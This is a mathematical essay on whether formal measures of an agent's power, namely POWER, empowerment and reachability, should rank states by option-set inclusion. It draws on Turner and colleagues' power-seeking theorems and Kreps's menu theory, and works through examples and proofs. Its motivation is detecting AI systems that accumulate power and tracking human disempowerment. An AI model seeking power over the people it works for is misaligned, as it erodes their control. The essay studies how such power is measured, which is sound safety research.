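# Option-set inclusion as a requirement on formal measures of power

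## States, menus and three scores of power

A formal measure of power gives each situation a number according to how much an agent could do from there. Option-set inclusion requires that if everything an agent could bring about from situation A is also open to it from situation B, then B must score at least as high as A. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, want such a measure in order to recognise an AI system that is amassing power, and to track how much power people retain as they hand more over to such systems. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, start from the observation that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. A score of this kind is meant to capture why.

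The requirement seems undeniable because an agent can ignore an extra option. Someone who has the corkscrew can leave it in a drawer and carry on exactly as before. In economics, Kreps (1979) applied the same idea to preference instead of power. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* studies people who choose a set of options now and one item from it later, and who regard any set as at least as good as each of its subsets.

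Economists have nevertheless disputed this. In the stock example, from Gul and Pesendorfer's *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), a woman decides in the morning where to have lunch. She wants the vegetarian dish, but she knows that by noon she will crave a hamburger, so she picks a restaurant that serves no hamburgers. She strictly prefers the smaller set of options to a larger one that contains it, which Gul and Pesendorfer call a preference for commitment. An extra option is sure to be harmless only if the chooser reliably picks the best item, ignoring the others takes no effort, and nobody else behaves differently because the option exists. Even someone who accepts that all three conditions hold may still doubt that a worthless or harmful option adds to anyone's power.

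### Markov decision processes and menus

The scores below are all defined on a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, which is the branch of machine learning that trains a system by rewarding it. An MDP has a finite set of *states*, each a complete description of the situation, and a set of *actions*. For every state and action, a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on earlier history.

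A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. A *reward function* $R$ attaches a number to each state and stands for a goal: the higher the number, the better that state serves the goal. The *discount rate* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for a little over a third. *Optimal value* is then the highest expected discounted reward that any policy $\pi$ can obtain from a state $s$:

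$$V^*_R(s,\gamma) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\right], \qquad s_0 = s.$$

Power concerns many goals at once, so Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, remove the reward function from the MDP and study what remains. Following a policy from state $s$ produces a *visit distribution*, a list of the discounted time the agent spends in each state. The entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The policy's value under any particular goal is the sum of each entry times that state's reward. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing one of the visit distributions available at $s$.

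Economists use much the same structure when they study *menus*, sets of options from which someone will later choose one. In Gul and Pesendorfer's example, a diner picks a menu in the morning and a meal from it at lunchtime. Similarly, an agent that moves into a state picks a menu of the futures it can bring about from there. We call this menu the state's *future set*. Its items can be described as end states, probability distributions over end states or visit distributions, and the choice can affect whether one set contains another.

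This model has a single decision-maker. Once a second party can respond, "the futures the agent can bring about" has no definite meaning until we specify what that party will do. Oberman (2026) makes this point in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* about a person who relies on an AI adviser.

### Three scores

Turner and colleagues define POWER, in capitals to separate it from the everyday word, as

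$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

The formula measures how much value the agent would get, on average, by perfectly pursuing a goal drawn at random from $\mathcal D$, starting from $s$. It subtracts the reward of $s$ itself because the agent has no control over already being there. Optimal value also tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and the factor in front cancels that growth.

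Turner and colleagues give some example values of POWER when every state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent can only stay put, has POWER 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can stay, or move to a second state and stay there, has POWER 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If the agent can visit the second state but has to come back after each visit, POWER is $(2/3+\gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, which is about 0.59 at $\gamma=0.9$, between the other two values.

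The result depends on $\mathcal D$. If $\mathcal D$ assigns all its probability to a goal that rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER, as Turner and colleagues point out. Oberman rejects POWER as a measure of what people lose to an adviser partly because it requires a distribution over goals.

Empowerment has no goals in it. Klyubin and co-workers introduced it in 2005, and it comes from the theory of communication. Treat the agent's actions as a message and the later state of the world as what a receiver gets. *Mutual information*, written $I(A;S)$, is the number of bits that learning the action $A$ removes, on average, from one's uncertainty about the state $S$. The empowerment of a state is the most that this number can be when the agent is free to choose its $n$ actions with any probabilities it likes:

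$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n \mid s),$$

where $S_n$ is the state after the last action. The formula gives how many bits an agent in $s$ could write into the world $n$ steps ahead. If every action has one certain outcome, as Salge and colleagues show, this reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in $n$ steps.

Empowerment measures potential, so an agent can have a great deal of it while sitting still. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish potential empowerment, the maximum in the formula, from the effective empowerment that an agent's actual policy achieves. In their example, a hiker standing on a summit with many trails leading down has potential empowerment, and exercises effective empowerment by setting off along them. Versions of empowerment also differ in whether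 the agent can adapt its actions along the way. Salge and colleagues mostly fix the whole action sequence in advance, while Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let each action depend on what has happened so far. This difference disappears when the agent takes only one step.

The simplest score to explain is reachability. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of one state from another as the best expected value of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps the journey takes. Adding this up over target states $y$ gives a score:

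$$\mathrm{Reach}(s)=\sum_{y}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(s;y)}\right].$$

A target contributes nearly 1 if the agent can reach it quickly and with certainty, and 0 if the agent cannot reach it. Dividing by the number of targets turns the sum into an average. With $\gamma=1$, speed doesn't matter, and each term is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching the target. Krakovna and colleagues wanted this measure to stop a robot from breaking vases as it crosses a room. They penalise an action by the average reachability it destroys, compared with doing nothing.

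A closely related measure uses goals instead of target states. For each goal a person might have, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take the discounted probability that the person would attain it if they tried. They raise each probability to a power $\zeta \ge 1$, add the results and take the logarithm. The probabilities come from a model of the person's behavior, and the person need not be an optimal planner. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) contains axioms for a score of this type, two of which bear directly on inclusion. The score must strictly increase whenever any goal becomes more attainable, and adding an unattainable goal must not change the score.

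### The axiom, weak and strict

Fix one way of describing futures, and write $F(s)$ for the future set of $s$ and $M(s)$ for its score. The *inclusion axiom* comes in two strengths:

- **Weak:** if $F(s') \subseteq F(s)$, then $M(s) \ge M(s')$.
- **Strict:** if $F(s') \subseteq F(s)$ and the two sets differ, then $M(s) > M(s')$.

Even a score that gives every state the number 7 satisfies the weak version, so passing the test shows only that a score avoids one kind of mistake. The strict version rules out the constant score, but it also implies that every new future adds some power, however pointless that future is.

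Writers who disagree about much else compare power by option-set inclusion. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that theorems about POWER do little to show that AI systems would disempower humanity, but explains those theorems by saying that one state affords more options than another if its set of visit distributions contains the other's. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines weak and strict power relations solely by inclusion between sets of probability distributions over final outcomes. Survival is one of Tarsney's examples. A living agent can do nothing, with roughly the same result as if it were dead, and it can also do other things.

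Tarsney also concedes that results built on this relation might seem too trivial to be interesting, and that the relation will rarely if ever rank the options of a real agent. Most choices remove some future options and add others. Oberman compares a person who is rich but housebound with one who is poor but mobile. Neither person's set of futures contains the other's, so the axiom does not rank them.

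Oberman accordingly defines power in two layers. The first compares future sets by containment, which ranks only some pairs. The second ranks the remaining pairs with a numerical score that must never fall when the future set grows. Oberman lists POWER and empowerment among the scores that meet this condition, but each score needs to be checked separately, and for empowerment the result depends on how one describes the futures.

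When neither of two option sets contains the other, the scores can disagree sharply. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues computed empowerment, their goal-attainment score and a third quantity (how much a person's behaviour reveals about their goal) in random one-step environments. The three were correlated, but they agreed on which state was best only about half the time. Ji and colleagues prove that in continuous state spaces, a state can have unlimited empowerment and still leave the agent almost no better able to adapt to a new reward. If all these scores satisfy the inclusion axiom, it is one of the few properties they share.

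### Small and Large

A simple example is enough to compare the three scores. An agent in a state called Small has two actions, one that leads with certainty to A and one that leads with certainty to B. A second state, Large, has the same two actions and a third that leads with certainty to C. Once the agent reaches A, B or C, it stays there permanently. If futures are described by their end states, Small has the future set {A, B} and Large has {A, B, C}.

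For POWER, let each state's reward again be an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. An optimal agent in Small compares the rewards at A and B, goes to the better one and collects it forever, so its optimal value is

$$R(\text{Small})+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\max\{R(A),R(B)\}.$$

Subtracting the reward of Small and multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ leaves only the maximum, whatever the discount rate. The probability that all $n$ draws fall below $x$ is $x^n$, so the highest draw averages $n/(n+1)$. This is 2/3 for Small, where $n=2$, and 3/4 for Large, where $n=3$.

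Empowerment over one step is the logarithm of the number of reachable end states: $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit for Small and $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits for Large. Undiscounted reachability, counting end states only, is 2 and 3. (With discounting, each end state is one step away and contributes $\gamma$, for totals of $2\gamma$ and $3\gamma$.)

| Score | Small | Large | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER, uniform rewards | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/12 |
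| One-step empowerment | 1 bit | 1.585 bits | 0.585 bits |
| Reachable end states | 2 | 3 | 1 |

If the goals are "end up in A", "end up in B" and "end up in C", the undiscounted goal-attainment score is also 1 and 1.585. It matches empowerment here because every goal is either certain or impossible.

All three scores go up, so on this pair they satisfy even the strict axiom, but they go up by different amounts. If Large had a hundred exits instead of three, the hundredth would add about 0.0001 to POWER, about 0.014 bits to empowerment and 1 to the count. The axiom constrains only the direction of the change, so we cannot use it to decide which of these rates is right.

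Here C is an ordinary end state, as likely to be good as A or B. Most disputes over the axiom arise when C is some other kind of option. C could be a duplicate of B, such as the same flat with a different number on the door, or a coin toss between A and B. It could be so bad that no one would ever choose it. It could also be a temptation, like the hamburger that the agent will choose at noon but wishes in the morning were not on the menu. In each case Large still has both of Small's exits.

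## When one state's futures contain another's

How Large's futures compare with Small's depends on what we list as a future. Suppose both states have one action that leads to A and another that leads to B, and Large has a third that tosses a fair coin and leads to A on heads and B on tails. If we list end states, both get {A, B}. Each set contains the other, so the weak axiom requires equal scores, and counting end states gives them. If we list what each action leads to, Small has two entries and Large has three, so counting entries scores Large higher. That count respects inclusion for the list of entries but not for the list of end states.

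### Lotteries over end states

The coin toss seems to add nothing because an agent in Small can toss its own coin. To account for this, we replace the list of outcome distributions with its *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of the distributions on the list. With three end states, every distribution over A, B and C is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty of reaching one of them. Small's hull is the edge from A to B, which already includes a fair coin toss as its midpoint. If the third action leads to C instead, the hull grows to the whole triangle.

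The hull gives the right answer for any agent that can randomise. Nasser (2017), in *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels*, proves this for communication channels, which turn an input into a random output much as a state turns an action into a random end state. One channel can imitate another by randomising its inputs exactly when the hull of its output distributions contains the hull of the other's. If the first channel's hull contains the other's output distribution for input $x$, that distribution is a weighted average of the first channel's output distributions, and picking the first channel's inputs with those weights as probabilities reproduces it. Conversely, picking inputs at random can only produce weighted averages, which lie in the hull. Nasser adds that two channels can imitate each other exactly when their hulls have the same corners. Adding a duplicate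 or a lottery over existing outcomes to a menu creates no new corners, so it doesn't enlarge the menu under this description.

The probability of reaching each end state also matters. Suppose a third state, Shaky, has the same two actions as Small and another that leads to A or C with equal probability. Shaky and Large can both lead to A, B and C, so a count of possible end states gives 3 for each. But Shaky's hull is only half of Large's triangle, because an agent in Shaky can't reach C with probability above one half. With independent uniform rewards, Shaky's POWER is about 0.698, between Small's 2/3 and Large's 3/4.

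So POWER breaks the weak axiom if futures are possible end states, since Shaky and Large then have equal sets but unequal scores. It obeys the axiom on this pair if futures are hulls of distributions. In general, a coarser description makes the weak axiom more demanding. Whenever one state's hull contains another's, its possible end states include the other's too, so comparing end states ranks every pair that comparing hulls ranks, plus some that hulls leave unranked. The strict axiom can instead cause trouble under the finer description. With hulls, the count of possible end states satisfies the weak axiom but fails the strict one, because it gives Shaky and Large the same score.

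### From end states to whole courses of action

A measure that depends only on where an agent can end up can miss differences in the routes available to it. Turner and colleagues compare two states from which an agent passes through one of several black states on its way to one of several red ones. From the first state, the choice of black state limits the choice of red, while from the second the agent can choose the two separately. Empowerment, which depends only on where the agent can be at step $n$, is the same for both states at every $n$. Yet only the second state lets the agent get both the best black reward and the best red reward whatever the rewards are, and POWER is higher for that state when rewards are independent and identically distributed.

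A visit distribution preserves some information about the route, namely the total discounted time spent in each state. Turner and colleagues list the visit distributions of deterministic policies, which form a finite set. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) also covers policies that randomise. If an agent tosses a coin at the outset to choose which of two policies to follow for good, its expected visit times are the average of the two policies' visit times. A policy that randomises at each step, looking only at the current state, can achieve the same average. The full set of achievable visit distributions is therefore the convex hull of the deterministic ones, a many-sided solid called a polytope.

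The corners of this solid are the futures that matter to an agent maximising expected reward. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that every reward function has an optimal corner, and every corner is optimal for some reward function. Some deterministic policies don't lie at a corner. If an agent can stay in either of two states, for example, alternating between them is never better than staying in whichever has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such a future dominated, and prove that removing all dominated futures leaves optimal value unchanged under every reward function.

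Oberman uses a finer record, the *occupancy measure*, which gives the discounted time spent on each pair of state and action, scaled so the total is 1. If an agent with a red button gains a blue button that does exactly the same thing, its future set grows, because this record distinguishes the two buttons and a log of states alone doesn't. The strict axiom therefore requires the redundant button to raise the score. POWER as defined earlier takes rewards on states alone, so it stays the same, which fails the strict axiom but passes the weak one.

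### Containment as agreement among all goals

Oberman calls one state at least as powerful as another when the first state's set of occupancy measures contains the second's, and notes that this holds exactly when the first state's optimal value is at least as high for every utility function. The second condition is the *dominance order*. Oberman traces the idea to Blackwell's 1953 work on comparing statistical experiments.

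The value of a future $f$ under a utility function $u$ is $\langle f,u\rangle$, the sum of the entries of $f$, each multiplied by its utility. Up to a constant factor, the optimal value at a state $x$ is the largest $\langle f,u\rangle$ among the futures in its future set $F(x)$. If $F(x)$ contains $F(x')$, the best future in $F(x')$ is also available at $x$, so the optimal value at $x$ is at least as high as at $x'$ for every $u$, which proves one direction of the equivalence.

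For the other half, suppose $F(x)$ does not contain $F(x')$. Then $x'$ offers some future $g$ that $x$ lacks. We need a utility function under which $x'$ does strictly better. Let $p$ be the point of $F(x)$ nearest to $g$, which exists because a polytope is closed and bounded. Take any other future $f$ in $F(x)$. The set is convex, so the straight line from $p$ to $f$ stays inside it, and a small step along that line can't bring us closer to $g$. The line must therefore leave $p$ at a right angle, or a wider one, to the direction of $g$:

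$$\langle f-p,\ g-p\rangle\le 0 .$$

Now use $u=g-p$ as the utility function. For every $f$ in $F(x)$,

$$\langle f,u\rangle\ \le\ \langle p,u\rangle\ =\ \langle g,u\rangle-\lVert g-p\rVert^2\ <\ \langle g,u\rangle .$$

Under $u$, every future available at $x$ is worth less than $g$, so $x'$ has the higher optimal value. The flat surface through $p$ at right angles to $u$ is called a separating hyperplane because all of $F(x)$ lies on it or on one side of it, and $g$ lies on the other side.

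The same construction works for hulls of end-state distributions, such as those of Large and Shaky. Large offers C for certain, while the closest option in Shaky is the coin toss between A and C. Subtracting the toss's distribution from the certainty of C gives a utility of −1/2 at A, 0 at B and 1/2 at C. An agent in Shaky can get at most 0 on average, by going to B or taking the toss, while an agent in Large can go to C and get 1/2. Every future involves the same total time, so adding 1/2 to each utility doesn't change the comparison. This gives an ordinary goal in which C is worth 1, B is worth 1/2 and A is worth 0.

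Nasser proves a counterpart for channels. Someone draws a message at random and shows it to the agent, the agent acts, and an observer sees the end state and guesses the message by a fixed rule. One channel's hull contains another's exactly when, for every set of message probabilities and every guessing rule, the agent's best chance of having its message guessed correctly is at least as high with the first channel as with the second. Each message works as a goal, and the reward for an end state is the probability that an observer who sees it guesses that message.

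If one state's futures contain another's, the first state's optimal value is at least as high under every possible goal, so the ranking doesn't depend on how likely each goal is. Averages of optimal value over goals therefore preserve the ranking, which is the starting point of the case for scoring a menu by its expected best choice. The ranking is also easy to break, because it fails if even one goal, however odd, has a higher optimal value in the second state.

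### Two states in one process

If $x$ and $x'$ are different states of the same MDP, neither state's set of occupancy measures contains the other's.

To see why, let $f(y,a)$ be the discounted time that an agent starting from $s$ spends in state $y$ taking action $a$, without the scaling to 1. An agent can be in $y$ because it started there or because it has just arrived from somewhere. The times therefore satisfy a flow equation, in which $T(y\mid x,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $x$ leads to $y$:

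$$\sum_a f(y,a)\;=\;\mathbf 1[y=s]\;+\;\gamma\sum_{x,a} f(x,a)\,T(y\mid x,a).$$

The term $\mathbf 1[y=s]$ is 1 for the start state and 0 for every other state. Moving the last sum to the left leaves this term alone on the right. The left side depends only on the record $f$ and the process, so together they determine the start state. Two different states therefore have no occupancy measures in common, and neither state's set can contain the other's.

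If we log states without actions, the sets for different states can overlap. Suppose a person can be at Home or at the Office and, at each step, can stay or cross over. With $\gamma=0.9$, discounted time totals 10 units. A person who starts at Home can spend anywhere from 1 to 10 units there, and a person who starts at the Office can spend anywhere from 0 to 9 units at Home. Either person can spend five units in each place. Logging actions distinguishes these two cases, because the person who started at Home makes about 0.56 more discounted crossings from Home to the Office than back, and the person who started at the Office does the reverse.

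Despite these overlaps, neither set contains the other, as a simple goal shows. If the reward is 1 in $x'$ and 0 everywhere else, an agent starting in $x$ needs at least one step to reach any reward, so its optimal value is at most $\gamma$ times the optimal value of starting in $x'$. In the example, a person who wants only to be at the Office gets 10 by starting at the Office and 9 by starting at Home. For any two different states, a goal that rewards only one of them makes that state the better place to start.

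Read literally, Oberman's containment order compares each state of a fixed process only with itself. It is more useful for comparing one state under different powers of action. Someone in a hallway with a key has every future they would have without it, because they can leave the key in their pocket. But this holds only if the model treats the key as part of the list of actions. If the key can get lost, it has to be part of the state. "Hallway with key" and "hallway without key" are then two different states, and the first can't be ranked above the second, because a person who values only standing in a hallway without a key would prefer the second. Oberman's theorem about advice makes the useful kind of comparison, since it keeps the task fixed and varies how much of a person's behaviour follows the adviser.

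Small and Large are two states of one process, so this problem affects them as well. Their sets of end states are nested, but their sets of visit distributions are not, because every distribution includes a visit to the state it starts from. There are three ways to recover the ranking, and each discards different information.

### Dropping the start state

The definition of POWER subtracts the start state's reward before averaging. We can make the same change to the futures themselves. With $e_s$ for a list that has a 1 at $s$ and 0 elsewhere, replace each visit distribution $f$ by

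$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,(f-e_s).$$

This records how the agent divides its discounted time from the next step onwards, scaled to add up to 1. The new set is the edge from A to B for Small and the whole triangle for Large, so Large's set again contains Small's. More generally, if every move available in one state is also available in another, with the same probabilities of leading to each next state, an agent in the second state can copy the first move of an agent in the first state and then act as that agent would. The second state's set then contains the first's, and its POWER is at least as high for any distribution over goals.

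Without the subtraction, the inclusion requirement fails. If the reward is 1 at Small and 0 everywhere else, raw optimal value is 1 at Small and 0 at Large. An average over goals that puts all its weight on this one therefore ranks the smaller menu higher, while POWER is 0 for both.

The failure doesn't need such an extreme goal. Let every other reward be uniform between 0 and 1 as before, and let Small be a comfortable place whose own reward averages $m$. Raw average optimal value then favours Small whenever

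$$m-\tfrac12>\frac{\gamma}{12(1-\gamma)}.$$

At $\gamma=0.5$, $m$ only has to exceed 0.583. At $\gamma=0.9$, it would have to exceed 1.25, which is impossible if rewards cannot exceed 1, so the start state distorts the ranking mostly for agents with low $\gamma$.

However, subtracting the first moment doesn't remove all the luck from the score. Oberman objects that a state that gets high reward whatever the agent does has high POWER, even though the agent controls nothing. For example, a dead end that always gives a reward of 1 has POWER 1, above Large's 0.75. This is a fair objection to POWER as a measure of control, but the example doesn't violate inclusion, because staying in that dead end is not one of Large's futures.

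The adjusted record also keeps every later moment, including those over which the agent has no say. Suppose a state X has only one move, which leads to Small. An agent in X can reach everything an agent in Small can reach, one step later. Under independent uniform rewards it spends its first step in Small, for an average reward of 1/2, and then gets the better of A and B for good:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(X)=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}+\frac{2\gamma}{3}.$$

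At $\gamma=0.9$ this is 0.65, against 2/3 for Small. The gap is $(1-\gamma)/6$, so it disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but it grows with longer delays. With ten forced steps instead of one, the last of them in Small, POWER at $\gamma=0.9$ falls to about 0.56.

If futures are end states, X and Small have the same set, and POWER breaks the weak axiom by scoring them differently. If futures are visit distributions with the start dropped, neither set contains the other, so the axiom does not constrain their scores. The second reading is easier to accept because delay can also raise POWER. If the stop in Small had an average reward of 0.9, X would score 0.69 at $\gamma=0.9$, higher than Small. The difference between the stopover and the destination changes the score, and waiting lowers it only when the stopover is worse.

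### Long-run cycles

Someone who thinks a short delay shouldn't count can ignore the journey and, in Small and Large, look only at the end states. Tarsney's power relation avoids the start-state problem in the same way, because it compares distributions over final outcomes. But many processes have no end states, such as the one in which a person keeps going between Home and the Office.

*Recurrent state distributions* cover both cases. To get one, we multiply a policy's visit distribution by $1-\gamma$, so that it sums to 1, and let $\gamma$ approach 1. The result gives the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. If we do the same to the flow equation, the term for the starting state contributes only $1-\gamma$ and vanishes in the limit, so we can no longer tell from the distribution where the agent started.

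Containment between different states then becomes common. If an agent in $x$ can get to $x'$ with certainty, it can go there first and then act as an agent starting in $x'$ would, and the detour doesn't affect its long-run behaviour. Once we allow randomising, the long-run set of $x$ therefore contains that of $x'$. Home and the Office have identical sets. In Turner and colleagues' running example, a small environment, the starting state has six recurrent state distributions: one from staying in a dead end, two on the left (staying in one state or alternating between two), and three on the right (staying in either of two states or alternating between them). The dead end has only the first of these, so its set lies inside the starting state's.

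"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies the idea to Pac-Man, treating "game over" as a state that the player can't leave. A player about to walk into a ghost can reach only that state by continuing, but can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes by turning around. The comparison doesn't depend on how many steps it takes to reach them.

In other cases the journey matters a great deal. A patient next door to a hospital and one a thousand steps away have the same long-run set if both are sure to arrive. Turner and colleagues limit the error from ignoring the journey when two states can reach each other in a single step with certainty. The POWER of two such states differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, that is 0.1 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.01 at $\gamma=0.99$. Over long distances the difference can be large unless $\gamma$ is very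 close to 1.

### Relabelled copies

The running example also contains two states that we still can't rank with either of these changes. From the left state, an agent can stay where it is or alternate between that state and a neighbour. From the right state, which has its own neighbour, the agent has the same two options and can also move to the neighbour and stay there. The right state clearly offers more, but the two sides share no states, so their futures have nothing in common, whether or not we include the start state, and even in the long run.

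Turner and colleagues compare such states by renaming. They swap the left state with the right one and each state's neighbour with the other's. After the swap, both of the left state's futures appear on the right state's list, which also contains one other future. In general, one set *contains a copy* of another if some renaming of states turns the second set into a subset of the first. The renaming must be an *involution*, meaning that it swaps states in pairs or leaves them alone, so applying it twice restores the original names. The flow equation still holds after the renaming, because the tap moves along with everything else. Their theorem about POWER requires copies only of the futures that are not dominated.

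How the four descriptions rank the pairs discussed so far, for $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1 except in the long-run column:

| Pair | Visit distributions | Start state dropped | Long-run cycles | Relabelled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, Large | no ranking | Large higher | Large higher | Large higher |
| X, Small | no ranking | no ranking | equal | no ranking |
| Home, Office | no ranking | equal | equal | equal |
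| Left, right | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking | right higher |

Renaming states ignores what they are and keeps only the pattern of moves between them. Suppose a prisoner can walk freely among three cells, and another person is confined to a two-room flat. If states record only where a person is, the prisoner's futures contain a relabelled copy of the other person's. Someone who thinks of power as the sheer variety of things one can bring about may accept ranking the prisoner at least as high, but someone who cares which things they are will not.

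Exact copies are also easy to break. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries they need as hard to satisfy, and note that irregular randomness in an environment can break them. If the left-hand agent's attempts to move fail one time in a hundred and the right-hand agent's never fail, the visit times no longer match and there is no exact copy, although the right state still looks at least as good.

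Even when one state's futures contain a copy of another's, goals can still disagree about which state is better. A goal that rewards only the two left-hand states gives the left state the highest possible value and the right state a value of zero. Swapping the names turns it into a goal that favours the right state. A copy therefore supports a claim about most goals in a family of renamed ones. It supports a claim about POWER under a particular distribution only if that distribution is unchanged by the swap.

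## The case for scoring a menu by its expected best choice

Averaging optimal value over goals gives a menu's *expected best choice*, the value an agent gets on average when it takes the best option for a goal drawn at random. If one state's futures include all of another's, the first state never scores lower. This score gives the inclusion axiom its strongest support because it explains why adding an option the agent can decline never lowers the score, and how much a useful option adds. The theory is older than POWER and was first used to describe people choosing restaurants.

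### A diner who cannot foresee tomorrow's taste

Kreps considers a diner who picks a restaurant now and a dish later. The diner values a menu of steak alone at 0.9, a menu of chicken alone at 0.1, and a menu with both at 1. These values make sense if the diner will crave steak with probability 0.9 and chicken with probability 0.1, and gets 1 from the craved dish and 0 from the other. Someone certain to crave steak would value the longer menu no more than steak alone, so the extra 0.1 comes entirely from uncertainty about future taste. Tjalling Koopmans, another economist, had started work on the subject in 1964 with *On Flexibility of Future Preference*.

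Kreps starts from the ranking of menus alone and asks which rankings could come from a diner like this. The dishes form a finite list, a menu is any non-empty part of the list, and the ranking compares every pair of menus consistently. Write $x\succsim x'$ if menu $x$ ranks at least as high as $x'$, and $x\sim x'$ if they tie. Kreps needs two axioms:

$$x'\subseteq x\ \Rightarrow\ x\succsim x',$$

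$$x\sim x\cup x'\ \Rightarrow\ x\cup x''\sim x\cup x'\cup x''.$$

The first is the weak inclusion axiom, applied to preference instead of power. The second is that if adding $x'$ to $x$ is worthless, it stays worthless when $x$ is enlarged. A diner who gains nothing from chicken when steak is available must like steak at least as much as chicken in every mood, and adding fish to the menu doesn't change that.

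Some rankings respect inclusion but fail the second axiom. A diner who cares only whether a menu has at least three dishes never ranks a menu lower for having more dishes. For this diner, adding chicken to a menu of steak adds no value, since two dishes are still too few, but adding it to a menu of steak and fish raises the menu's rank. No list of moods could explain this, because in any mood where chicken beats both steak and fish, it also beats steak alone. Someone can therefore accept inclusion without accepting expected best choice.

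Kreps proves that a ranking satisfies both axioms exactly when there is a finite list $S$ of tastes, and a utility $U(b,s)$ for each dish $b$ under each taste $s$, such that the ranking orders menus by

$$V(x)=\sum_{s\in S}\ \max_{b\in x}\,U(b,s).$$

$U$ already includes the probabilities. For example, a taste that has probability 0.9 and makes steak worth 1 contributes 0.9 to any menu with steak on it.

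One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Enlarging a menu can't lower any of the maxima, which gives the first axiom. If adding $x'$ to $x$ leaves the sum unchanged, it leaves every maximum unchanged, so under each taste $x$ already has something at least as good as anything in $x'$. The same is true of any menu that contains $x$, which gives the second axiom.

The other half must construct tastes from the ranking alone, and it builds them from the menus. Given a menu $x$, we add every dish that would not improve it. By the second axiom, adding all these dishes together does not improve it either, so the enlarged menu ties with $x$. We call a menu *full* if any missing dish would improve it. For each full menu $y$ other than the complete list, we define a taste that gives a positive number $w_y$ to every dish missing from $y$ and zero to every dish on it. Under that taste, the best dish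 on a menu $x$ has value $w_y$ if $x$ contains a dish that $y$ lacks, and zero otherwise. The score of $x$ is then the sum of $w_y$ over all full menus $y$ that do not contain $x$.

We now choose the numbers $w_y$, starting with the highest-ranked full menus and working down. Any full menu that strictly contains $y$ ranks strictly above $y$, so its number is already fixed when we get to $y$. We can then choose $w_y$ large enough to put $y$ below every menu that ranks above it and level with the menus it ties with. In Kreps's example, steak alone and chicken alone are both full menus. Steak alone yields a taste for chicken only, and chicken alone yields a taste for steak only. Setting their numbers to 0.1 and 0.9 respectively gives back the original values.

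Kreps's theorem shows that anyone who accepts both axioms and can rank every pair of menus ranks them as if scoring each by its expected best choice, even if they have never thought about future tastes. The theorem is not an argument for inclusion, because Kreps assumes inclusion.

### Tastes with negative weight

Kreps's tastes are not unique. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), give the example of a person who ranks menus by their number of items. That ranking satisfies both axioms, and quite different lists of tastes reproduce it. One list has a taste for each item, under which that item is worth 1 and the others 0, so the sum is the number of items. Independent uniform rewards also reproduce the ranking, since the best of more draws is higher on average. As long as every option leads to an end state with certainty, POWER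 with those rewards ranks menus in the same order as a count of their items.

Dekel and co-authors remove most of this freedom by letting menus contain lotteries. Suppose one menu offers A for certain or a coin toss between B and C, and a second menu adds a coin toss between A and B. The three single-item tastes give both menus the same score, because the best available chance of each outcome is the same in both. With independent uniform rewards, the second menu's average score is higher by 1/96, because the new toss is the best choice whenever B beats A and A beats C, which happens one time in six.

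With lotteries available, inclusion turns out to have a very exact meaning. Dekel and colleagues drop the inclusion axiom and keep a few others, chiefly an *independence* axiom: if one menu is better than another, it stays better when we mix both with a third menu in the same proportions. For a finite list of tastes, the score they arrive at is

$$V(x)=\sum_{s\in S}\mu(s)\ \max_{\beta\in x}\,U(\beta,s),$$

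where $\beta$ ranges over the lotteries on the menu and $U$ is expected utility. The weight $\mu(s)$ may be negative. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007), in a corrigendum to *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, found that the original continuity axiom was too weak for this result and supplied a stronger one.

Adding the inclusion axiom back makes every weight positive. Suppose there are finitely many tastes, each with a cut-off, and a menu contains every lottery that exceeds none of the cut-offs. We can choose the cut-offs so that each forms part of the menu's boundary. Raising the cut-off for one taste then enlarges the menu and improves the best available lottery under that taste, while the best under every other taste stays exactly as good as before. If that taste had negative weight, the larger menu would score lower, which inclusion forbids.

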